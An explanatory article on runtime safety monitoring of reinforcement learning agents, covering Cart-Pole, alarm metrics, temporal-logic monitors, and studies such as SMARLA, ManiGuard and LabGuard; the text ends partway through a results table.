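# Runtime safety monitoring of deep reinforcement learning agents

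## What a trained agent is and what a runtime monitor does

A deep reinforcement learning agent is a neural network that has learned by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which action to take in each situation. Researchers and companies have tried such agents in driving, robotics and the control of radio networks. Training produces a large set of numerical weights rather than a list of rules that an engineer could read and approve. A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the trained agent while it operates and raises an alarm when the agent breaks a stated safety rule or is about to.

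The idea is older than deep learning. Software engineers check ordinary programs this way under the name runtime verification, a field named after a 2001 workshop. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues set out its languages and terms in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*. Learned agents are harder to check, mostly because nobody wrote down how they are supposed to work.

### Cart-Pole

Cart-Pole, a small teaching problem, has all the necessary parts. A cart runs on a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent must keep the pole upright. The rules come from *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used open-source library of such problems. At each step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1, including the last. The run ends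 when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the run reaches its step limit (500 in the current version, 200 in the older one).

Researchers write a problem like this as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, here every combination of the four numbers, and A is the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. R(s, a) is the reward, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action, and an episode is one run from a start state to an end state.

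Many agents choose actions by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward, discounted by γ, that follows from taking the action and then acting as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. A trained network only approximates these Q-values, and the policy picks the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0.99, a Cart-Pole state with 200 good steps ahead is worth about 87, and a state 20 steps from the end is worth about 18. When both Q-values drop, the network's estimate of the remaining run has shortened, but the drop alone doesn't show whether the pole is falling or the cart is running out of track.

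*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses Cart-Pole with the safety property that the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the centre, since beyond that it could pass the border and cause damage. A fallen pole is a failure at the task but does not violate this property.

### Why a high reward is not evidence of safety

The Cart-Pole reward has no special penalty for leaving the track. A cart that runs off at step 150 has earned 150 points, the same as if the pole had fallen then. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained an agent that averaged 193 points out of 200, which is close to mastery by the usual measure, but it left the track 99 times in 1,000 test runs.

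The obvious fix is to penalise the agent for violations, as two other problems in the same study do. In Mountain-Car, where the agent must rock a car with a weak engine out of a valley, the penalty for crossing the left border was 200 points, and the agent crossed it in 132 of 1,000 runs. In a highway simulation, the penalty for a collision was 10 points, while driving fast in the right-hand lane earned at most half a point per step, and 59 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. Training maximises average reward, so a policy can score well while accepting an occasional penalty, or without ever having learned how to avoid it, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

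Santhosh GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) counted task failures and safety failures separately in *CORE-RL*, over 10,000 runs per agent. Agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm, to maximise reward alone never failed the task in either of two navigation problems, but they exceeded the permitted safety cost in 10.6% of runs in one and 19.5% in the other. A variant that also penalised safety costs during training lowered those figures to 2.0% and 3.7%, but failed the task in 5.8% and 10.1% of runs. The researchers trained only one policy per algorithm and problem, so the comparison between algorithms is weak. The results still show that a policy can complete its task in every run and exceed the safety limit in about a tenth of them.

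### What testing and proof leave open

A violation in every tenth run is easy to find before release. Rarer ones are the trouble. If a policy breaks its property in a share p of runs, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so to see at least one violation with probability 1 − ε a tester needs about

n = ln ε / ln(1 − p)

runs. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, built a testing tool around essentially this calculation and tried it on Gymnasium programs. A violation rate of 1% takes 390 runs to expose with 98% confidence. A rate of 0.1% takes just under 7,000 at 99.9% confidence. Those numbers are manageable in a simulator, much less so on a physical machine with a supervisor standing next to it.

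Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, describe a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training. By the formula above, a 95% chance of seeing one fall takes roughly 330,000 test runs, which is more than the number of training episodes. Instead of sampling starting positions at random, they trained a predictor on the failures of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and used it to pick difficult positions. This cut the typical search from 110,000 episodes to 33. The result is a good reason not to dismiss testing, but the method depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble the earlier versions' failures, and on the test conditions resembling the real ones. On one of their navigation problems, the best agent that Santhosh GS and colleagues tested failed, on the task or on safety, in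 2.9% of runs without added noise and in 68% of runs with moderate random noise on both its observations and its actions.

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds in every case. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) contrasts this with searching for counterexamples, which can find bugs but guarantees nothing when it finds none. For a neural network f, the basic question is whether any input x in a set X gives an output f(x) in a set Y of forbidden outputs.

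That question is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm settles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof of this result and showed that the problem stays hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from units such as the ReLU, a standard type that passes on a positive input and otherwise outputs zero. If we fix which case applies to each unit, the network becomes linear and linear programming can answer the question quickly, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations.

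NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and tools do verify many real networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on an annual contest where seven tools competed under time limits, and they still call neural network verification an open problem. Verification is not trivial even for Cart-Pole, as results in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) show. One tool tried to map all the inputs that lead a Cart-Pole policy to a forbidden output, and after 32 seconds it had mapped about three quarters of them.

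Faster tools would not close the second gap, which is that the question above covers only one decision while the 2.4-unit rule covers a whole run. "Never push right near the right-hand edge" can't replace that rule, because a controller may have to push right briefly, so that the pole leans left, before it can bring the cart back. A proof about whole runs needs a model of how the cart moves, and Marzari and colleagues name scale as the main bottleneck for such proofs. The proof also holds only for the model, so it does not cover a cart that moves differently because of a worn bearing.

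### What goes into a monitor and what comes out

A runtime monitor checks only the run in progress, so it doesn't have to search through all possible runs. At step t its input is the record so far, (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where o is an observation and a is an action, plus any extra signals the agent exposes, such as Q-values. Its output is either a verdict on the safety property or a risk estimate between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm when the verdict is "violated" or the risk reaches a chosen threshold. Because the monitor checks a single run, it proves nothing about any other. It must also finish its calculation within a step or two for the answer to be useful.

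In Cart-Pole, detecting a violation only requires checking whether the cart's distance from the centre is greater than 2.4. This check is always correct if the position sensor works, but by the time it detects a violation, the cart is already off the track. Detection is still useful because it can stop a machine before it does further damage, and engineers can use it to identify which recorded runs were unsafe.

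Predicting a violation leaves more time to respond, but the prediction can be wrong. A crude predictor might raise an alarm when the cart passes 2.0 units while still moving outwards, though some of those carts would have turned back. SMARLA is a more elaborate predictor that learns which patterns in the Q-values of past runs tend to end in a violation.

An alarm prevents nothing unless something acts on it, such as a backup controller that takes over or a shield that replaces an unsafe action before the motor receives it. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for robots, between supervision, which judges progress and deviation from the expected course, and guardrails, which can veto an action.

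When Zolfagharian and colleagues tested their predictor, they let every run continue after the alarm to see whether the violation occurred. This is the right way to score predictions, but it doesn't measure how many violations an intervention would have prevented. In live use, if the backup controller steps in and the cart stays on the track, nobody knows whether the cart would have left the track without the intervention.

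### What the engineer can see

The design of a monitor depends on how much of the agent can be inspected. Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. White-box access covers everything, including the network's architecture and weights, the reward function and the training data. Grey-box access covers the agent's inputs and outputs and the training data. Black-box access covers only observed inputs and outputs, which in their definition include Q-values.

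A monitor cannot always see an agent's Q-values. *Learning from the Test* (2026), which describes a method for testing agents, assumes that a black-box tester sees only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Santhosh GS and colleagues describe an even narrower arrangement, in which a vendor protecting its intellectual property supplies a sealed program or a remote service that takes in states and returns actions. Their example is a telecom operator that must approve control policies from several vendors for antenna tilt or transmission power. A monitor that needs Q-values could not run there unless the vendor exposed them, and some policies output an action directly and have no Q-values.

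An engineer without the training data can still record every observation and action in a run, check the record against the safety property, and label the run safe or unsafe. A few thousand labelled runs are enough to train a simple predictor. The engineer can also query the policy with slightly altered observations to see whether its action changes. However, the engineer cannot directly check whether current conditions resemble those of training. The closest substitute is to compare current conditions with the engineer's own test runs, which shows only whether they resemble the conditions tested.

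### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose an engineer tries a predictor on 1,000 Cart-Pole runs, of which 100 end off the track. The numbers are invented.

| | Run ends in a violation | Run stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | 90 | 45 |
| No alarm, or too late | 10 | 855 |

Recall is the share of violations that the monitor caught in time, 90 of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remainder, 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs with an alarm, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, 90 of 135, or 67%. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), here 0.77.

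Published F1 scores need checking because the same monitor can get different scores depending on how F1 is calculated. In this table, the F1 for safe runs, treating "safe" as the class to detect, is 0.97. Macro F1, which averages the scores for safe and unsafe runs equally, is 0.87. Weighted F1, which weights each score by its number of runs, is 0.95. The highest of these scores mostly reflects performance on the easy cases.

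Precision also depends on how often violations happen. If recall stays at 90% and the false-alarm rate at 5%, but only 10 runs in 1,000 are unsafe, the monitor catches 9 violations and raises about 50 false alarms, so precision drops to roughly 15%. Test sets often contain a higher proportion of unsafe runs than normal operation does, so an operator who has read only the test report may be surprised by how many alarms are false.

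AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a predictor without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. AUROC is useful for comparing predictors, but it does not change when violations become rarer, so a predictor with a high AUROC can still have the 15% precision just described.

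It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is per step or per run. If a monitor raised a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, and these errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of safe 200-step runs.

Lead time is the time between an alarm and the violation it predicts. An alarm at step 120 before a violation at step 150 has a lead time of 30 steps, which is enough if the backup controller needs 10 steps to slow the cart but too short if it needs 40. The required lead time depends on the machine and its backup controller, and it has to be set before the table is filled in because it determines which alarms belong in the top row. An average lead time can also mislead, because a mean of 30 steps may include several alarms that came only 2 steps before the violation.

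## Turning a safety requirement into a monitor

The Cart-Pole property is easy to write because it depends only on the cart's position, which the agent already receives. On a real machine, engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent and have to work out which quantities to watch, what limits to set, and how the monitor itself could fail.

### From accident to requirement

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for doing this, treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst lists the accidents and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of every controller, human or machine, with the commands and feedback between them. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for the wrong length of time. The analyst then identifies possible causes of each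 dangerous case and writes a requirement to address each cause.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to "Have Leash", a planned flight test. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would be a modified F-16 or a Learjet with a safety pilot on board. A run-time assurance system would check each of the network's commands and alter any that would bring the two aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of its permitted airspace. A separate envelope monitor would track quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and hand control to the safety pilot if any went out of range.

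The analysis lists five accidents, from death or injury to a failed mission, and six hazards. The first hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain. For the wingman and the lead, it becomes the condition

√((E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²) − d ≥ 0

where E, N and U are the east, north and upward positions of the wingman (W) and the lead (L), and d is the minimum safe separation.

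Most of the requirements for the monitor deal with ways in which it could have this formula right and still fail.

| Possible cause of failure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The calculation takes too long | The system must find its answer within a portion of the time allotted to each cycle |
| A position report is wrong | The system must check inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and tell the pilot if one is unreasonable |
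| The network sends no command | The system should use the last command, or assume the current manoeuvre continues if there is none |
| One component sends feet per second and the next expects knots | Output must match the units and format that the receiver expects |
| The crew switches the system back on when the aircraft is already too close or out of bounds | The interface must check for this and warn the crew first |
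| The envelope monitor develops a fault | It should default to pilot control, and the pilot must learn of the fault |

Hobbs and colleagues also found that the crew would have to enter new airspace boundaries in flight, so the interface needs to check that the aircraft starts far enough inside them. They left several numbers for the design stage, including the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms, and they describe the requirements as early work. Because they did the analysis before any flight, it cannot show whether a monitor that met all the requirements would have been good enough.

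### Temporal logic

"Close the jar before lifting it" sounds clear, but it doesn't settle whether a robot that never touches the jar has complied. Temporal logic forces the engineer to decide. The most common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), starts from atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each step, such as "the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre". It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), and adds operators for time:

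- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.
- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q may never happen, in which case p must hold throughout.

The Cart-Pole property is G(|x| ≤ 2.4), where x is the cart's position. Manganaris and colleagues use the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room when it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. With the brackets written out, the formula is

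G F office₁ ∧ G F office₂ ∧ G(busy → ¬conference) ∧ F breakroom

### From formula to automaton

LTL describes infinite runs, but a monitor has seen only the beginning of one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) therefore uses three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise. Once the verdict is true or false, it never changes.

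Their method turns any LTL formula into a small machine that gives these verdicts:

1. Translate the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite runs.
2. In each automaton, mark every state from which at least one infinite run is still acceptable.
3. Read the run so far into both automata. If the formula's automaton can't be in a marked state, no continuation satisfies the formula, and the verdict is false. If the negation's automaton can't be in one, no continuation violates the formula, and the verdict is true.
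4. Make both automata deterministic, so that each is always in exactly one state, and combine them into one machine.
5. Merge states that behave identically.

One example is a rule for C++ programs that no thread may start before initialisation has finished, written (¬spawn) U init. The resulting monitor has three states. It begins in "not yet known", moves permanently to "false" if a thread starts first, and moves permanently to "true" once initialisation finishes. If both happen in the same step, the verdict is true, because the formula restricts only the steps before initialisation.

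Steps 1 and 4 can each increase the size exponentially, so in the worst case the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. In practice this rarely matters. Bauer and colleagues tried the method on a standard collection of specification patterns, and almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. The Cart-Pole monitor needs only two states, "not yet known" and "false". Running a monitor takes one table lookup per step.

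### Which properties a monitor can decide

A safety property, in the strict sense, is one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by anything that happens later. A co-safety property is one whose every success likewise shows up after finitely many steps. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a property monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a final verdict. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, as are some others.

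| Formula | Final verdicts it can reach | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|
| G p | false | yes |
| F p | true | yes |
| p U r | true or false | yes |
| F p ∨ G r | true | yes |
| G F p | none | no |
| X p ∨ G F p | true, but only at the second step | no |

For the last formula, if p does not hold at the second step, the monitor can never reach a verdict. Researchers call such a beginning an "ugly" prefix. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) formally characterises several competing definitions of monitorability.

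A monitor may never reach a verdict, even for a monitorable property. On a safe run, the monitor for G p outputs "not yet known" forever. Reinforcement learning episodes usually have a step limit, so a Cart-Pole monitor that knows the limit can output "true" at the end. Adding a time limit can also make an unmonitorable property monitorable. "The robot always eventually returns to its charger" has the form G F p, and no finite record can prove or disprove it, but "the robot never goes 600 steps without charging" is a safety property.

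All this assumes that the monitor can see every proposition in the formula. Bollig also considers errors that are invisible to the observer. In one of his examples, the observations after an error are identical to those of a normal run, so no monitor can detect it. In another, every error eventually produces a signal that a monitor can detect, but the delay has no upper bound, which makes the monitor a poor trigger for a backup controller.

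### Measuring the margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) can distinguish a cart in the middle of the track from a cart at the edge, even when the verdict for both is "not yet known". Its propositions compare a real-valued signal with a threshold, and its operators can carry time limits, as in "always between 0 and 10 seconds". Each formula also has a robustness value, which is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when the run violates it. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) explains that the magnitude measures how strongly the run satisfies or violates the formula.

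For "always |x| ≤ 2.4", the robustness value is the smallest margin so far:

ρ = min over t of (2.4 − |xₜ|)

Suppose the monitor reads the positions 0.3, 1.1, 1.9 and 2.2. The margins are 2.1, 1.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so ρ = 0.2. In larger formulas, "and" and "always" take the minimum, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "not" changes the sign.

When margins measure different quantities, their minimum can depend on the choice of units. Suppose a second condition limits the pole's lean to 12 degrees and the pole is at 9. The margins are 0.2 units for the cart and 3 degrees for the pole, so the cart determines the robustness value. If the engineer records the angle in radians, the pole's margin becomes 0.05 and the pole determines the value instead, although nothing physical has changed. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units, giving 0.08 for the cart and 0.25 for the pole.

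The value 0.2 describes only the run so far. An online monitor can report an interval that contains every robustness value the complete run could still have. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives an efficient algorithm for formulas with a time limit, and *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) treats this interval as the classic form of online monitoring. If the cart's position can't exceed 4.8 units, the interval after four readings is from −2.4 to 0.2. The upper end can't rise, because the cart has already been within 0.2 of the limit. The verdict becomes false when the upper end drops below zero.

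### Why a correct monitor warns too late

If the fifth reading is 2.5, the robustness value falls to −0.1 and the monitor correctly raises an alarm, but with no lead time.

Suppose the cart at 2.2 is moving outwards at 1 unit per second, and that it can slow down by at most 2 units per second every second (ignoring the pole). It needs v²/2a = 0.25 units to stop, so even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will stop at 2.45, off the track. It had to start braking by 2.15 to stay on. A cart standing still at 2.2 is in no danger, but its robustness value is also 0.2, because the formula contains the cart's position and not its speed.

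Bauer and colleagues proved that their monitors reach a verdict as early as possible, but their definition covers every continuation that can be written down, even one in which the cart jumps back to the centre. Bollig's more general definition includes only the continuations that a model of the system allows. With a model of the cart's brakes, the verdict would become false as soon as the cart passed 2.15 at that speed.

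A verdict of "false" comes too late to prevent a violation, because it means that no safe continuation is left. To leave time for a response, a monitor has to raise its alarm while the verdict on the original property is still "not yet known".

The simplest way to do this is to monitor a stricter property. For a cart moving outwards, the engineer could require |x| + v²/2a ≤ 2.4, with an allowance for the backup controller's reaction time. Hobbs and colleagues faced the same problem with a wingman that is still at the minimum separation but closing too fast to avoid a collision. Their design keeps the aircraft within a smaller set of states from which a safe command always exists. Other monitors keep the original property and forecast its robustness value.

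### Scoring robots against formulas

A late verdict does no harm when a monitor is used to judge runs rather than stop them. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses automaton monitors to score robot arms on 200 simulated household tasks, such as taking a dish from a cluttered table without knocking anything over. The 1,000 scenarios consist of each task's original version and four variations that change the target's colour, the wording of the instruction, the position of the objects or the room.

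The safety formulas use only G and W, so every violation occurs at a definite step. At each step, software reads the positions, contacts and liquid particles from the simulator and determines which propositions are true. The automata then label the step safe or identify the rule the robot broke. The run continues after a violation, so a robot can break a safety rule and still complete its task.

The policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the monitor works the same way for both because it reads only the state of the simulation. Across more than 23,000 runs, each fine-tuned policy broke a safety rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs. Two policies completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), but one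 broke the rules in 23.8% of runs and the other in 17.5%.

The most useful result concerns inaction. Before fine-tuning on the benchmark's demonstrations, three policies had no violation in 78% to 83% of runs, while completing fewer than 2% of tasks. In half to four-fifths of those "safe" runs, the robot never touched any of the relevant objects. Peng and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate among runs in which the robot did touch something. The two rates are linked:

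violation rate = share of runs with contact × violation rate among those runs

Fine-tuning the policy π₀.₅ raised the share of runs with contact from 41% to 84% and lowered the violation rate among those runs from 54% to 21%, so its overall violation rate fell from about 22% to 18%. For a smaller model, SmolVLA, the violation rate among runs with contact also fell, but contact became so much more common that the overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made SmolVLA more likely to commit a violation once it made contact.

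These monitors receive exact information that a real robot has to estimate. Peng and colleagues also scored a physical robot arm against the same specifications and found only partial agreement with the simulation.

### Compiling written rules

Many safety requirements already exist as manuals and procedures written for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates laboratory rules into monitors for robots. A language model processes each rule and fills in six fields: the type of constraint, the substances or objects involved, the actions it applies to, the condition to check, the severity, and the response. For example, a rule about hydrochloric acid includes "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations". The actions are pouring, transferring and mixing, and the condition is that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance. A compiler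 uses the fields to select and configure a ready-made check. The resulting monitor acts as a shield that can pass, modify or block each action.

The researchers collected 203 rules and paraphrased them to make 812 examples, and five annotators reviewed each one. They tested the system on rules from sources absent from its training data. The best version scored an F1 of 79.4 (out of 100) at identifying the actions a rule applies to, but it reproduced the condition exactly in only 23.1% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be harmless differences in form, but a person still has to check each condition before anyone relies on it.

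Unsafe events fell from 39.5% with monitors compiled from the language model's output before fine-tuning to 23.8% with monitors from the fine-tuned model. This comparison measures the benefit of better translation, not the benefit of having a monitor. With simple pattern matching and no language model, unsafe events were at 34.2%. With the best version, the false intervention rate was 6.2% and the robot completed 81.2% of its tasks.

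Translation errors are hard to notice in operation. If the model leaves "pour" out of the list of actions, the monitor never activates when the robot pours, and the lack of an alarm looks the same as safe operation. The compiler rejects rules that it cannot turn into a check. This is better than running a faulty check, but each rejected rule leaves a hazard uncovered until someone writes the monitor by hand.

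### Properties that no sensor measures

Both systems need data on what is in each container or where each object is. A robot with only a camera has no variable for "the gripper is holding the block". The usual remedy is to train a separate detector for each such concept. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares images instead.

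A pretrained vision network turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Similar scenes tend to have nearby embeddings. The engineer supplies a few reference images of the concept. The proposition counts as true when the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is at most a threshold ε, and its robustness value is ε minus that distance. The temporal operators then work as before.

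In one example, the specification requires an object to always remain ungrasped, and the reference images show it ungrasped. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. With ε = 0.409, the margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The minimum is negative, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth frame, in which the robot has grasped the object.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the distance threshold ε. Kapoor and colleagues use recorded runs with known labels to set it, either by picking the value with the best F1 score or by using conformal prediction to limit how often the monitor misses the concept. For conformal prediction, the engineer finds the greatest distance at which the concept was present in each run, then sorts these distances. With 99 runs and a permitted error of 10%, ε is the 90th smallest. In at least 90% of new runs from the same conditions,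 on average, the monitor will then recognise the concept in every frame where it is present.

The paper presents the second method as the choice for safety, but whether it is cautious depends on the formula. If the concept is a danger to avoid, a larger ε produces more alarms and fewer misses. If the concept is a condition that must always hold, as in the grasping example, a larger ε makes the monitor slower to detect a violation.

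In a simple simulated driving task, the monitors had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85 when checked against the true state. In one variant of the task, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the average F1 was 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two other embedding methods, but F1 was only 0.593 on a block-sorting task.

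On recordings of real robots, the average was 0.813, and the monitor put the phases of the task in the right order in four of five episodes. In the fifth, the vision network failed to distinguish between different phases, and changing ε cannot fix this. Five episodes are too few to establish how reliable the method is. Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model, scored 0.390 when asked about the same images, but it is a small model from 2024, so the result doesn't show how current models would do.

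### When the specification is wrong

Bauer and colleagues proved that their automaton matches the formula, but the proof does not show that the formula matches the requirement, and even specialists make mistakes in writing the formula. Have Leash includes desirable conditions that guide training but that the run-time assurance system does not enforce. Under one of them, the wingman should fly at or below the lead's altitude when it is close, but the formula requires the lead to be strictly higher, so flying at the same altitude would count as a violation. Another limits the closing speed to less than 10 feet per second, but its formula gives an expression for the speed and omits the limit. A compiler would reject the second formula but accept the first, so only someone who compared the first with the text would find its error.

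A missing pair of brackets can cause a larger error. Manganaris and colleagues print the conference-room rule as G busy → ¬conference. By the usual convention, G applies only to "busy", so the formula means that if the room is always busy, the robot must not be in it at the first step. The robot could enter the room during every meeting without violating this, as long as the room was free at least once. The survey's text makes the intended meaning clear, but a compiler would use only the formula.

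Other errors come from the software around the formula. The files released with ManiGuard use the letter U for the weak until, but most tools interpret U as the ordinary until. ManiGuard also ignores a violation that occurs before the robot has touched anything, on the grounds that the robot didn't cause it. Because the score depends only on the first violation, a run that starts this way counts as safe even if the robot later breaks something. Peng and colleagues report that this happened in none of their runs, but it could happen if the scoring rule is reused elsewhere.

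A correct specification can also leave out a danger. The run-time assurance system in Have Leash does not account for the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues make the safety pilot responsible for that danger. They also require the pilot to know which conditions the system does not protect against.

One inexpensive check is to write a few short runs by hand, decide what the verdict on each should be, and compare. Here are three plausible formulas for "close the jar before lifting it":

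| Run | (¬lifted) W closed | (¬lifted) U closed | G(lifted → closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | safe | violation | safe |
| Close, then lift | safe | safe | safe |
| Lift, then close | violation | violation | violation |
| Close and lift in the same step | safe | safe | safe |
| Close, reopen, then lift | safe | safe | violation |

The three formulas agree on the runs an engineer would think of first. They differ when the robot does nothing, and when it closes the jar, reopens it and then lifts it. If the rule is meant to prevent spills, only the third formula is right.

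## Predicting violations by learning from safe and unsafe runs

The stricter property |x| + v²/2a ≤ 2.4 gives an early warning, but writing it requires knowing how the cart brakes. An engineer without that knowledge can instead train a classifier on a few thousand recorded, labelled runs to estimate from the first part of a run how it will end. SMARLA does this with the agent's Q-values as its only input. Zolfagharian and colleagues published the full version in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2025.

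### Collecting runs and grouping states

Zolfagharian and colleagues started each agent from many initial states and let it act without interference. At every step they recorded the state, the action and the Q-value of each available action. They labelled a run unsafe if it contained a violation.

Almost every recorded state is unique, so a classifier can't learn much from the fact that a run passed through one of them. SMARLA therefore sorts states into abstract states, which are groups of states that the monitor treats as one. It divides every Q-value by a bucket size d and rounds up. Two states belong to the same group if the results match for every action:

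⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for all actions a

For Cart-Pole, the researchers used d = 0.11. Take three states with invented Q-values:

| State | Q(left) | Q(right) | Buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.97 | 60.03 | 546, 546 |
| B | 60.05 | 59.96 | 546, 546 |
| C | 60.07 | 59.96 | 547, 546 |

Bucket 546 covers values above 59.95 and up to 60.06. States A and B share an abstract state, even though the agent would push right in A and left in B. State C differs from B by only 0.02 in one value but has its own abstract state. Any grouping with fixed boundaries produces cases like these.

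The buckets are fairly fine. With γ = 0.99, an accurate Q-value of 60 means about 91 more steps, and losing one of those steps lowers it by about 0.4, or nearly four buckets. But Q-values measure reward, so they can be the same for a falling pole and a cart leaving the track, in which case SMARLA groups the two states together.

Zolfagharian and colleagues considered two other ways to group states. Grouping by the agent's preferred action alone is too coarse, since it could leave Cart-Pole with only two groups. Grouping by what happens next requires a model of the environment, which a black-box monitor doesn't have.

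| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Unsafe runs among them | 215 | 279 | 222 |
| Recorded states | 424,962 | 247,035 | 115,730 |
| Bucket size d | 0.11 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Abstract states | 1,659 | 13,171 | 136 |

### From visited states to a risk estimate

SMARLA turns each run into a row of zeros and ones, with one digit for each abstract state. The digit is 1 if the run visited that state at least once. The row doesn't record how many times the run visited each state or in what order. A Cart-Pole run becomes a row of 1,659 digits.

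A random forest learns to classify the rows. It is a collection of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the run visited abstract state 212. Each tree is built from a different random sample of the runs, with a random selection of tests available at each branch, so the trees' predictions differ somewhat. The risk estimate is the average of these predictions. The researchers chose a forest because it handles many inputs and runs quickly on small devices. A prediction took a few milliseconds, and the forest was more accurate than the single decision tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier they also tried.

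In operation, the monitor repeats the same steps at every time step:

1. Read the Q-values of all actions in the current state.
2. Round them up to find the abstract state.
3. Set that state's digit to 1, where it stays for the rest of the run.
4. Pass the row to the forest and get a risk estimate.
5. Raise an alarm if the estimate meets the decision rule.

The forest trains on complete runs, including the violation at the end, but in operation it receives incomplete runs. A row from step 10 contains far fewer 1s than any row in the training data, which may partly explain why the early estimates are poor. In all three problems, accuracy starts low and climbs steeply, between steps 30 and 40 in Cart-Pole and between steps 2 and 5 on the highway.

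### Violations caught and lead times

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new runs of each problem. It caught all 99 violations in Cart-Pole, all 132 in Mountain-Car and 40 of the 59 collisions on the highway.

They compared three decision rules. The plain rule raises an alarm when the risk estimate reaches 50%. The other two put a confidence interval around the estimate. One raises an alarm when the upper bound reaches 50%, and the other when the lower bound does. The times below are averages, measured in steps.

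| Problem | Rule | Time of alarm | Lead time | Shortest lead time | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Upper bound | 41 | 105 | 67 | 11 of 901 |
| | Plain estimate | 49 | 96 | 46 | 2 of 901 |
| | Lower bound | 57 | 83 | 8 | 0 of 901 |
| Mountain-Car | Upper bound | 21 | 74 | 57 | 2 of 868 |
| | Plain estimate | 33 | 63 | 32 | 1 of 868 |
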